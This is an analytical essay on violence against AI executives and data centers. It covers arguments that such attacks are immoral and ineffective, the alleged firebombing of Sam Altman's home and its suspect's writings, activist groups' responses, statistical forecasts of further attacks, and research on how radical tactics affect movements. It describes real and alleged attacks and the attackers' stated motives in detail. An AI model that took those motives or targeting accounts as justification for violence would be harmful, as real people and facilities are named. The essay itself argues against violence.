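The higher the stakes, the more harm a mistaken attack could do. If an attack raised the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would cause eight million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Someone who wrongly thought the attack would lower the risk by that much could use the same arithmetic to conclude that it would save eight million lives in expectation. So the size of the stakes can't justify an attack when nobody can reliably tell whether it would help.

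### Lawful alternatives

Yudkowsky thinks only an international ban could work, because a data center in any country could produce the AI that kills everyone. His organization has drafted a treaty that would confine specialized AI chips to a limited number of supervised data centers. He compares the treaty to the agreements that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported those agreements despite their hostility.

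One reader objected in the comments on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that those agreements came only after Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis. Another asked what people should do if the law does not act. This is a hard question for anyone who shares Yudkowsky's forecast, because lawful campaigning may well fail. But a firebomb would be no more effective if a treaty failed.

Politicians have also shown some willingness to listen. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares in February 2026. Yudkowsky recalls telling the backers of a proposed national ban on new data centers that it would not affect data centers abroad. The backers later added limits on chip exports.

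### Morality and self-deception

Campaigners who stress that violence wouldn't work face the complaint that they would approve of it if it did. Mowshowitz answers that violence would be immoral even if it were effective, and that people talk about effectiveness because that point is less obvious than the moral one. Yudkowsky also denied that he would approve, and linked to his older essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argues there that people easily convince themselves that harming others serves the common good, so they should keep to rules against it even when an exception seems justified.

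A lone attacker is especially likely to make this mistake. He has to judge the risk, the effect of the attack and the alternatives while frightened or angry, often with nobody to correct him. If he feels sure that he has found the rare case where killing would help, his confidence is poor evidence that he has.

Most people allow some exceptions to the rule against violence. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay cited Parliament's war against Charles I, in which the rebels arguably had a better claim than the king to be upholding the law. But Parliament was an established assembly whose authority many people recognized, so its example does little to justify violence by one man acting on his own theory.

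### Airstrikes and treaties

In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that governments should halt the training of the most powerful AI systems and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He added that nuclear-armed countries should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban. Critics have cited the article ever since as proof that he supports violence.

Yudkowsky replies that a government would know a treaty's rules in advance and could avoid an airstrike by obeying them. Nobody can avoid private attacks this way, because each attacker decides for himself what to punish. A treaty would also apply everywhere, while a private attack on one data center would leave all the others running.

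The dispute is partly about countries that never sign an agreement. When readers discussed Yudkowsky's TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, one said he was proposing attacks on countries whether or not they had joined. Another answered that a country that openly flouted the Biological Weapons Convention might also face military force, even if it hadn't signed. The argument continued in 2026, when the podcast host Liron Shapira defended the proposal in a debate by saying it had the same structure as any other international law.

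Yudkowsky complains that opponents misquote him as calling for "bombing" data centers. The paraphrase is less unfair than he suggests, since an airstrike is a kind of bombing. But leaving out the treaty makes a proposal for governments sound like advice to individuals. He has withdrawn and apologized for a separate remark, in which he imagined the United States and China agreeing to use nuclear weapons to enforce a ban.

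Someone can still reject the proposal as too dangerous without calling it incitement. A nuclear war would kill far more people than any firebomb, so the proposal's defenders can't say that state enforcement is acceptable because it does less harm. They have to argue that governments would act openly under known rules and that the treaty would work.

### What Daniel Moreno-Gama allegedly believed

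The best-documented case in which fear of extinction may have led to an attack is that of Daniel Moreno-Gama, who is accused of firebombing Altman's home. He has pleaded not guilty, so his motive remains an allegation.

The Justice Department's complaint describes a three-part document that police allegedly found on him. In a part titled "Your Last Warning," he allegedly wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that if he was going to urge others to kill, he must "lead by example." Another part discussed "our impending extinction." The last part was a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself.

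The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) quotes "A Eulogy for Man," an essay from Moreno-Gama's blog. The essay compares the arrival of superior AI to the conquest of weaker civilizations by stronger ones and complains that "a few insecure men at the top" made the choice for everybody. It also praises a "Warrior" who is willing to kill for his ideas.

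He had also posted in campaigners' online forums. In December 2025 he wrote on PauseAI's public server that "it's time to actually act," and a moderator warned him. On Stop AI's forum he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Journalists at Longview Investigations noticed that question months before the attack and asked him to elaborate. He replied that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs," a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the health insurance executive Brian Thompson.

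If the writings are genuine, fear of extinction was at least his stated reason. They don't show that he would have been peaceful without that fear, and he apparently took as his model a killing that had nothing to do with AI. His lawyer told reporters that he had a history of autism and mental illness, according to Bloomberg Government. Autism would not explain an attack, but the acute psychosis she describes might affect how someone acts on a fear that many others live with peacefully.

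The line about leading by example suggests that he hoped to inspire others. If so, telling him that one attack can't stop AI might not have changed his mind. In Compact, Conor McGlynn draws on the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon to suggest another motive, that violence can give people who feel powerless a sense of control. Someone who wanted that feeling might attack without expecting to reduce the risk.

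### How Stop AI and PauseAI responded

The November 2025 alert at OpenAI concerned a founder of Stop AI whom the group had expelled. Stop AI said in a statement, reprinted with WIRED's report, that he had assaulted a member who refused him access to money and that he had renounced nonviolence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reports that he thought almost anything he did was justifiable because OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth." He seems to have accepted something close to the argument for violence that other campaigners reject.

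Stop AI warned the police and the major AI companies. City Journal, which is critical of the movement, credited the group for speaking up. But the group ended its statement with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader found this inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared that the group's cofounder might attack them.

PauseAI's American branch said it had split from Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law. Its volunteers sign a pledge of nonviolence, and organizers vet protest signs for anything that might suggest violence, including pictures of blood.

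PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the April 2026 firebombing and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that when Moreno-Gama asked Stop AI whether he would be banned over violence, the group answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting there. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he posted 34 messages in about two years, none explicitly calling for violence, and attended no events. PauseAI also argued that without peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone."

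It is plausible that these groups steer people away from violence, but these two cases give only mixed support for that. The rules kept talk of violence off the forums, yet Moreno-Gama was apparently still interested in violence when he left. Stop AI's commitment to nonviolence did not restrain its own cofounder, although his colleagues noticed the change in him and warned others. Anyone the groups did talk out of violence would not have made the news, so the number of such people is unknown.

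### The dispute over rhetoric

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticized both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize "young, anxious followers" even if it doesn't call for violence. Lubrano, whom Goldman also quoted, cautioned that groups that want regulation or a pause are easily confused with people who want to destroy technology by force.

Russell Lundberg argues in HSToday that fear for all humanity can make almost any act seem justified. Anger over a lost job or a changed neighborhood, by contrast, has "a natural ceiling," because the person wants something concrete and could be satisfied. He adds that few people believe in the threat to humanity intensely enough to kill over it.

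One death can look small next to extinction, as he rightly says, but people who fear extinction also want something concrete, usually a treaty or a halt, even if it is very hard to get. Kaczynski, his other example, was defending freedom and wanted revenge, so that case is weak evidence about whether fear of extinction leads to violence. Personal grievances can also lead to killing, as when the Yorkshire croppers killed William Horsfall in a dispute over their trade. Fear of extinction is a known or alleged motive in only two of the eight incidents in the middle count, the firebombing and the November 2025 threat.

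Yannick Veilleux-Lepage puts more of the blame on executives who present AI as unstoppable. He told a panel in July 2026 that they were "inflaming some of the grievances," according to The National. Warnings of extinction can also make people desperate if they offer no way to prevent it, but campaigners for a treaty tell people that they can still do something.

Campaigners reply that nobody should withhold a true warning because a few people might misuse it. Yudkowsky accepts that leaders must ask supporters to stay peaceful, but says important speech should not be "held hostage to the whim of any madman." Transformer adds that decades of dire warnings about climate change have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because most climate warnings don't predict that everyone will soon die.

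Speakers can change their wording without hiding their forecast. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, wants people to be open about the risks but less apocalyptic. Mowshowitz would keep even the starkest forecasts, such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies," if the speaker believes them. He would drop words such as "murderer" and any suggestion that AI companies brought an attack on themselves. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, made a similar judgment when it parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down." Sherman said he regretted the language.

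Mowshowitz's rule has little downside, since a forecast loses no information when the speaker leaves out the insult. But the rule might not prevent much violence if the forecast itself motivates people to commit it.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Knowing the order of events in each case would help show whether warnings of extinction lead to violence. Mowshowitz notes that nobody knows how much PauseAI's rhetoric influenced Moreno-Gama and how much his existing feelings led him to its server. Older messages and medical records might show which came first. If he was interested in violence before he heard the warnings, they may have influenced his choice of target more than his desire to attack.

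Attackers' writings could help distinguish between Weiss-Blatt's explanation and Veilleux-Lepage's. If campaigners' warnings are the main cause, attackers should mostly repeat forecasts of extinction, but if talk of inevitability matters more, they should quote executives and dwell on having no say. "A Eulogy for Man" contains both fear of extinction and anger at a few powerful men, so it fits either explanation.

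The timing is weak evidence against warnings having a fast, strong effect on violence. Public concern about AI jumped in 2023, the year of the TIME article, but the first attack with an alleged extinction motive came three years later. With only one such attack, a slow or rare effect remains possible.

To test Lundberg's claim, researchers would need to know whether attackers who fear extinction continue for longer, or accept more deaths, than attackers with a local grievance. Two alleged cases are far too few to show this. Studies of other apocalyptic movements could provide some of the evidence if they included the many movements whose members waited peacefully for the end.

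Researchers could also test wording by showing people the same forecast with and without blaming particular people, or with and without suggesting a lawful way to respond, and then measuring support for violence. Few people who approve of violence commit it, so the results would be more useful for choosing between phrases than for predicting attacks. Even if warnings were proven to lead to violence, whether to give them would also depend on how likely extinction is and whether public concern can help prevent it.

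## Estimating how likely further attacks are

The record of past attacks gives a rough starting point for estimating how likely further attacks are. Grievances and frightening forecasts help explain why somebody might attack, but not how often attacks will happen. The question "Will there be more violence against AI?" is too vague to have a probability, because it has no deadline and covers everything from a broken window to a murder.

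The estimates here cover the United States, Canada and Europe, where all 20 incidents in the record took place, from December 6, 2026, to December 5, 2027. They concern four separate events:

- Sabotage: someone deliberately damages property because of its connection with AI.
- An attack on a person: someone uses force against a person, or shoots at or firebombs that person's home, because of a connection with AI or a data center.
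- A death: an attack of either kind kills somebody other than the attacker.
- A lasting organized campaign: a group carries out its first attack in the period and goes on to make at least five, mainly against AI, over at least a year.

The estimate depends heavily on how the forecasting question defines an attack. Nobody was hurt at Ron Gibson's house or Sam Altman's, so a forecaster who required an injury would count zero past attacks on people instead of two.

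### The simplest model

If attacks happen at random, at a constant average rate, and one attack doesn't make another more likely, they follow a Poisson process. The chance of no attack in the next t years is then e^(−rt), where r is the true rate of attacks per year. At one attack a year, about 37 percent of years would have none.

Nobody knows the true rate, so the calculation averages e^(−rt) over every possible rate. It gives more weight to rates that fit the record of N attacks in T years. It also needs a prior, which is the weight each rate gets before anyone looks at the record. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, which weights each rate by 1/√r. Combined with the record, the weights become proportional to r^(N−0.5) × e^(−rT), and the averaging gives a short formula:

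Chance of at least one attack = 1 − (T/(T+t))^(N+0.5)

The fraction T/(T+t) is the length of the record divided by the combined length of the record and the forecast period. Each past attack multiplies the chance of no attacks in the forecast period by that fraction. The extra 0.5 comes from the prior and in effect adds half an attack to the record. Without it, a record with no deaths would imply that a death next year was impossible.

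No attack in the past two years caused a death, so for a one-year forecast N is 0, T is 2 and t is 1. The fraction is 2/3, and its square root, 0.82, is the chance of no death in the next year. The chance of at least one is therefore about 18 percent. There were two attacks on people in the same period, so for these N is 2. Raising 2/3 to the power of 2.5 gives a 0.36 chance of no further attack, so the chance of at least one is about 64 percent.

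The full record goes back to January 2024, which makes T about 2.93 years. The extra time contains no other attacks on people, so both estimates fall.

| Event | Past events (N) | Chance in the next year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Death | 0 | 14% |
| Attack on a person | 2 | 52% |
| Sabotage, strict count | 3 | 64% |
| Sabotage, middle count | 5 | 80% |
| Sabotage, broad count | 13 | 98% |

These figures look more precise than they are. With two attacks in 2.93 years, the 90 percent credible interval for the true rate runs from one attack every five years to nearly two a year. The chance of at least one attack next year would be 18 percent at the bottom of that range and 85 percent at the top.

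The strict count of attacks on AI is five, and the dispute over CSIS's study of left-wing violence was partly about a count that small. The study found that far-left attacks in the United States had outpaced far-right ones in the first half of 2025, as Axios' *Study* (2025) reported. LAist quoted one objection: "Five is a really low case number."

The choice of prior matters most when no event of that kind has happened yet. A forecaster who gave every rate equal weight before seeing the data would use N+1 instead of N+0.5. That would raise the estimated chance of a death from 14 to 25 percent, but the estimated chance of an attack on a person only from 52 to 59 percent. Three years without a death is not enough evidence to show which prior is better.

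### Where the model goes wrong

The rate may be rising, since both attacks on people happened in 2026 and every count of incidents went up that year. If the rate doubles, the effect is the same as doubling the length of the forecast, so t becomes 2. The chance of an attack on a person then rises from 52 percent to 1 − (2.93/4.93)^2.5, or 73 percent.

The rate of attacks can also fall. CSIS's *Jihadist Terrorism in the United States* counted 73 attacks and disrupted plots from 2013 to 2019. A forecaster who assumed a constant rate would have expected about 52 more over the next five years, but there were 18, after the Islamic State had lost its territory. Attacks over AI could also become rarer if executives became harder to reach. SpaceX paid $4 million in a year to Elon Musk's private security firm, double what it had spent two years before, according to AlterNet. But Yannick Veilleux-Lepage,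 cited by The Soufan Center, suggests that attackers may turn from well-guarded executives to unprotected local officials, in which case the total might not fall.

Attacks may also come in clusters. The shooting in Indianapolis and the firebombing in San Francisco were four days apart. Two dates picked at random from the whole record would fall that close together less than 1 percent of the time. Coincidences that people notice afterward always look unlikely, and a higher rate in 2026 would make this one less surprising. Still, if one event set off both attacks, or the first inspired the second, it would be fairer to count them as a single outbreak. N would then be 1, and the chance of another outbreak would be 36 percent. But an outbreak can contain dozens of attacks, as the British phone mast fires did.

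Better reporting can make violence appear to increase, and this problem affects the sabotage estimate most. Gunfire at a councilor's house would have made the news in 2024 too, although a reporter might have missed the connection with a data center.

The estimates depend as much on how attacks are classified as on how they are reported. If evidence emerged that the gunfire at Altman's home two days after the firebombing was aimed at him over AI, N would be 3 and the chance of another attack on a person would be 64 percent. The estimate for deaths is even more sensitive, and would rise from 14 to 36 percent if the San Diego mosque killings were counted as an attack on AI.

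The choice of start date can distort the estimate most. Someone who became interested in April 2026, when the attacks on people began, might start the record on April 6. Two attacks in eight months would then give a 90 percent chance of another within a year. But a record that starts on the day of an attack is bound to contain one, and excluding that attack, as one should, lowers the figure to 75 percent. Starting with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives 43 percent, provided there were no such attacks in 2023. January 2024 is also a somewhat arbitrary start date, but it doesn't depend on when an attack happened.

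### Comparing AI with other conflicts

We can check these figures against a longer record of similar violence. In ISD's review of American plots and attacks in 2025, seven incidents made up 9 percent of the total, which implies about 78 in all. If one or two percent of those concerned AI, there would be about one a year. That is close to the rate of attacks on people in the AI record, though ISD's total also includes plots.

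Protests are another possible reference class. ACLED, which records protests and political violence worldwide, counted close to 75 American demonstrations against data centers in the first four months of 2026, more than 40 percent of them in April. Its *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) describes one violent attack connected with the issue in that time, the shooting at Gibson's home. There is no evidence that the shooter attended any of the demonstrations, so these counts do not show that one in every 75 demonstrations leads to a shooting.

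The worldwide figures are no better as a guide. In ACLED's *Raleigh Report* (2026), riots made up 11.3 percent of more than a million protests and riots over about six years. At that rate, eight or nine of the 75 data center demonstrations would have been riots. But riots more often arose from elections and political disputes, and many were in countries such as India and Bangladesh, so they are a poor comparison for a disagreement over zoning in Indiana.

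Threats are too common to be much use in predicting attacks. The Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton University recorded 550 threats and acts of harassment against American local officials in 2025, over all kinds of issues. Even if one in fifty had led to a shooting, 539 of them would not have.

#### Deaths

Nuclear power is a useful comparison because it includes countries where opposition stayed mostly peaceful. It met organized opposition in at least ten Western countries, and in one of them, Spain, the armed group ETA murdered people who worked on the Lemóniz plant. Treating these killings as one outbreak in the 15 years from 1975 to 1989 gives about a 9 percent chance each year of a new deadly outbreak somewhere in the ten countries. Counting ETA's four fatal attacks separately gives 25 percent. The lower figure fits AI better, since no armed group with popular support has taken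 up opposition to AI.

Another method is to estimate the number of future attacks on people and the share that kill. Three of Kaczynski's 16 bombs killed somebody. If attacks on people over AI were as deadly, the chance of a death next year would be about 14 percent, which matches the simple model. If they killed as rarely as the roughly 200 incidents in which American environmental and animal rights activists targeted people, the chance would be less than 1 percent. Many of those incidents were only threats or harassment, so that figure is too low for gunfire and firebombs. ACLED also points out that recent American assassins have had easy access to guns, unlike most European opponents of nuclear power.

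#### Organized campaigns

The formula gives 14 percent for a lasting campaign too, since none has happened. That is probably too high. Since Kaczynski's first bomb in 1978, three of the small groups described earlier (CLODO, ITS and the Vulkangruppe) have each started a series of at least five claimed attacks on technology. Three in about 48 years gives a 7 percent chance of a new series in any year, against any technology. The list leaves out larger movements such as the Animal Liberation Front, and probably groups that few people remember. AI also attracts much more hostility now than nanotechnology did when ITS began.

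HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* says it "may be too early" to describe anti-AI violence as an organized movement. The Counter Extremism Project also warns that two incidents don't establish one. A campaign seems more likely to come from an existing group, because the Vulkangruppe already has the people and has named AI data centers as a target. A new series of attacks by that group would not meet the definition used here, though it could do just as much damage.

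#### Conflicts that nobody remembers

Comparisons like these are reliable only if the cases are representative. Suppose 20 technologies meet organized opposition and someone dies in five of the disputes. If historians write books about those five and only two of the others, a reader of the books would find deaths in five of seven cases, or 71 percent, when the true share is 25 percent.

A reference class of angry campaigns against a technology should include those that ended in a vote or a budget cut, which makes them easy to forget. American opponents of supersonic airliners persuaded Congress to stop funding one in 1971. Many American towns have fought over fluoride in their drinking water, mostly through referendums and council votes. Neither dispute appears in histories of terrorism.

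### Published forecasts

Most published outlooks are hard to score because they give neither a probability nor a deadline. In September 2025 RANE, a risk intelligence company, called property damage the most likely form of attack and mass-casualty attacks unlikely. It also said an assassination attempt on somebody associated with AI was "only a matter of time." Seven months later prosecutors accused a man of trying to murder Altman. If a jury agrees, RANE's prediction will have come true, but without a deadline it could never have been proved wrong. RANE also made a more specific prediction, that lone attackers would be more willing than organized cells to target people, and the April attacks seem to fit it so far.

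On November 5, 2025, The Soufan Center wrote that online threats to sabotage data centers "may soon" turn into real attacks. Arsonists hit the Meudon site in France that month, but the first serious attacks in the United States were on people's homes rather than data centers. In May 2026 the center warned that local elections could become a "pressure cooker" for violence against candidates who supported data centers. That warning could be checked after the November elections. There was no recorded attack of this kind on a candidate in the months between, though one election season without an attack is weak evidence against a warning that something "could" happen.

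In an outlook for ICCT dated May 11, 2026, Lubrano expected a sustained number of low-level attacks and sabotage, and said that high-profile and copycat attacks might follow. Since then, there have been three recorded incidents of claimed or confirmed damage and no confirmed attack on a person. This is consistent with the forecast, but many other outcomes would have been too. To make the forecast testable, Lubrano would need to specify how many attacks count as "sustained" and who will count them.

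ACLED made the most testable prediction, though it concerns lawful protest. It predicted on its *United States and Canada* page that data center demonstrations would "likely increase" before the midterm elections, which anyone can check against ACLED's monthly counts. The history of new terrorist causes that McCabe examined for CSIS in October 2026 would be a good reference class for campaigns if it included the causes that never turned violent.

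The Soufan Center (2026) has also collected explicit threats against data centers posted on X and Reddit from July 2025 to July 2026. Researchers could in principle test whether threats rise before attacks do, but with so few attacks that year, they would have almost nothing to compare the threats with.

Forecasting platforms avoid some of these problems by setting a deadline and rules in advance. Manifold's *Will there be an assassination attempt on a CEO*, a play-money question that was open by December 2025, runs until January 1, 2035. It covers the heads of at most five major AI labs, initially OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An alleged victim's word is not enough to settle it. Users still argued about the difference between a failed attempt and a thwarted plan, and one complained about the ten-year wait. The wording matters for the attack on Altman's home, which prosecutors call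 attempted murder and the defense calls a property crime. A price on Manifold would therefore partly reflect what traders expect a court to decide, and would be weak evidence of how likely the next attack is.

The Brier score is a standard way to score a probability with a deadline. It squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 52 percent scores 0.23 if there is an attack and 0.27 if there isn't. A forecast of 95 percent scores almost zero if there is an attack and 0.90 if there isn't, so people who are sure of more violence would score very badly after a year without an attack.

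### Estimates for the coming year

The ranges below combine the model with the comparisons. They are judgments, and a reasonable person could move any of them by several points.

| Event by December 5, 2027 | Simple model | Range | Main reason for the range |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Sabotage | 64–80% | 80–95% | Missing cases and a probable rise in 2026 |
| Attack on a person | 52% | 35–75% | One outbreak at the low end, a doubled rate at the high end |
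| Death | 14% | 5–20% | Few attacks on people, but some with guns or firebombs |
| Lasting organized campaign | 14% | 3–10% | Such campaigns have been rare against any technology |

A quiet year would lower the estimates, but not by much. With no attack on a person by December 2027, the model's estimated chance of an attack in the following year would fall from 52 to 43 percent. One more attack would raise it to 55 percent, and two would raise it to 64 percent. The current lull is also weak evidence of a low attack rate, because even at two attacks a year, about one in four eight-month periods would pass without any.

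Court findings could change the estimate as much as new attacks could. Evidence that the firebombing of Altman's home had nothing to do with AI would leave only one attack on a person in the record, and the estimate would drop to 36 percent. An arrest in Indianapolis might show whether the shooter acted alone and whether the note was sincere.

More angry meetings of the kind Gliha and Freeman describe should change the estimates only slightly, because threats are much more common than attacks. Several attacks in different places under one name would be a much stronger sign of a campaign. A single killing would change the estimates most, raising the model's estimated probability of another fatal attack in the following year to 29 percent, compared with 11 percent after a year without a killing.

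## What disruption and violence do to a cause

An attack can change how people see the attacker's cause even if it stops no project. Sociologists call one such change the radical flank effect, in which a radical group's actions help or harm more moderate groups on the same side. The effect is positive if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable, and negative if outsiders blame the moderates for what the radicals did. Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, defines radicals and moderates by how legitimate they seem to outsiders, so a group can be radical in one decade and moderate in the next.

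Support for the radicals, for the policy they want and for milder groups can change independently. A driver stuck behind a climate blockade might come to despise the protesters and think better of a milder group without ever changing his mind about oil.

### Donations to civil rights groups

Haines's original 1984 study tracked donations to seven major American civil rights organizations between 1957 and 1970. Social Change Lab, a British research group, summarizes the study as showing that white donors gave more to moderate organizations such as the NAACP because more radical ones existed. Haines found no sign of the "white backlash" that many people assume occurred.

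Waging Nonviolence (2022), a publication for activists, treats this as good historical evidence that radicals help moderates. It is weaker evidence about violence, because Social Change Lab's example of a radical organization is the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the nonviolent group led by Martin Luther King. Donors are also a small and unusual part of the public. And causation may run the other way, since a radical group may turn to extreme tactics when it sees moderates getting all the attention.

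### Survey experiments

Experiments avoid that last problem because researchers choose at random which protest each participant reads about. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six such experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia, a psychology website. People supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalized property, and this held for causes as different as animal rights and opposition to abortion. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the cause itself less. Participants thought the extreme actions were immoral and identified less with the people who took them. The dilemma is that the same actions can also pressure institutions and make more people aware of a movement.

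Participants in those experiments judged the movement that had used the extreme tactics. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. Participants read about an activist group whose demands and tactics were each either moderate or radical, and then about a second, peaceful group whose description was always the same. The first experiment, with 1,116 people, was about animal rights, and the radical activists blocked traffic and poured blood on meat trucks. In the second, with 1,656 people, radical climate activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

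Radical tactics raised average support for the peaceful group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100 in the second. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would be the stronger supporter of the peaceful group about 54 percent of the time. In the first experiment, radical tactics also reduced support for the radicals themselves by almost a full point on the same scale, four times what the peaceful group gained.

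The more radical demand, to end all fossil fuels within a year instead of phasing them out over 15 years, made no significant difference to how people saw the other group. If the same is true of AI, Stop AI's call for a permanent ban does little to make PauseAI look moderate, though its blockades might.

Simpson and colleagues warn that their design probably favored a positive result. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easy to notice, and nobody tried to persuade them that the groups were really one. In politics, a movement's opponents try to persuade people of this.

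A larger experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, tested a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, who read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transportation or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the group and for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. A more moderate climate group did not benefit. Given the sample's size and quality, that result is a good reason to doubt that a positive flank effect is dependable.

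Studies also do not consistently find a drop in support for climate policy. Joly found that people disliked obstructive climate protests but did not significantly change their view of the activists' goals. In two studies by Nylund and colleagues, described in Anthropocene Magazine (2025), blockades and spray paint hurt the activists' image but not the wider movement's. Those studies had only 178 and 511 participants, however, so they could easily have missed a small drop.

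Few of these experiments involved injuries or attacks on homes. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues tested both in *The Radical Flank*. In their first experiment, 485 British participants read a fake news story about a campus food protest. A peaceful group gained support when a second group had injured a security guard. In the other experiment, 455 Americans read about a campaign against fracking in which the radicals rioted and vandalized the mayor's house. According to Faunalytics, which summarizes research for animal advocates, the peaceful group's overall gain was not significant this time, and the radicals lost support relative to it. The American story also said that the two groups had once been united, which may have made the peaceful one seem less innocent.

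### Two climate campaigns

In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil spent five days blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab knew about the protest in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after it. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the study in an academic journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

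A United Nations climate summit opened the day before the blockade and may have affected the results. Social Change Lab argues that the summit can't explain the whole pattern, since greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies. The argument is reasonable, but people who followed the news more closely that fortnight may have learned more about both groups.

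People who were more aware of Just Stop Oil were, if anything, slightly less supportive of climate policies, though this could be chance. The average may hide opposite changes in two groups. People who already identified with Friends of the Earth seemed to become a little more supportive of climate policy, and people who didn't seemed to become a little less supportive.

*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) covers the group's whole three-year campaign. Just Stop Oil was very good at getting attention but bad at explaining its demand, which was to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. In a survey of 250 people, 83 percent had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Only 16 percent of the public had a favorable view of the group.

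British newspapers mentioned the licenses in 106 articles in March 2023 and 1,304 that August, after a surge in coverage of the protests. That summer the public turned against a ban on new licenses, but by early 2025 it supported one again. Most of the people who switched were Conservative voters. Hardly anyone knew that the ban was Just Stop Oil's idea, so Berglund and colleagues think government arguments about energy security swayed these voters.

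The government also tried to link the protesters to the opposition. Grant Shapps, a minister, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil," and the government used the group to justify tougher protest laws. Labour later took office and kept to its ban on new licenses. Berglund and colleagues conclude that the campaign did not turn the public or policymakers against climate policy, but they say nobody can tell whether Labour would have acted differently without it.

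German media coverage suggests that a flank effect can be brief and depend on the audience. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight news outlets. It tested whether coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, changed attitudes toward Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorized marches. More coverage of Last Generation in the previous 30 days was associated with more favorable articles about Fridays for Future and friendlier comments at left-leaning outlets, but more hostile comments at right-leaning ones. Over longer periods the benefits disappeared, and the effect on comments at left-leaning outlets became slightly negative. People who comment on news sites are hardly typical, but the pattern fits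 the split that Social Change Lab noticed in Britain.

### Riots and votes in the United States

Sympathy matters to a movement partly because it can change elections. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, when the Democrats were the party closer to the civil rights movement. It compared counties within 100 miles of a recent protest with similar counties with none nearby. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points near nonviolent protests. It fell by 2.2 to 5.4 points in mostly white counties near violent protests.

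Violence might have broken out in places that were already turning Republican. To account for this, Wasow compared counties by how much rain fell in the week after Martin Luther King was assassinated on April 4, 1968. There were 137 violent protests within the month, nearly all of them in that first week. Rain keeps people indoors, but a wet week in April should have no other effect on how a county votes in November. Wasow estimated that a violent protest nearby lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in mostly white counties. Rainfall just before the assassination, or later in April when the streets were calmer, made no detectable difference to the vote.

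The direction of this effect is more certain than its size, because simpler comparisons for the same month gave a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points. Wasow also simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the violent protests, and the Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about 75 percent of the runs. But the simulations also assumed that King was still alive, which might have changed the election for reasons unrelated to the riots.

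According to The World's *The power of protest* (2020), a protest where both police and protesters were violent got almost three times as much coverage in The New York Times as a peaceful one. That coverage was often about disorder, though, and public concern about crime and riots rose with it. Peaceful protest advanced civil rights most when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters.

A later riot apparently won support for some of what the rioters' community wanted. Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) studied the 1992 Los Angeles riot, which began after a jury acquitted four police officers who had been filmed beating Rodney King, a Black man. About a month later, Californians voted on funding for public schools and for universities, as they had in 1990. Many people saw better schools as a way to help poor Black neighborhoods, but they didn't see university funding that way. From 1990 to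 1992, support for school funding in the Los Angeles basin rose by 4.9 percentage points relative to support for university funding. The rise was 7.3 points among Black voters and 2.8 among white voters, and it was largest near where the riot started.

Other large Californian counties showed no such change. The shift seems to have come more from people registering and voting than from people changing their minds, since surveys found no change in Black residents' views on education spending. The riot killed more than 50 people. Its effect on the vote is also hard to separate from the effect of anger at the verdict.

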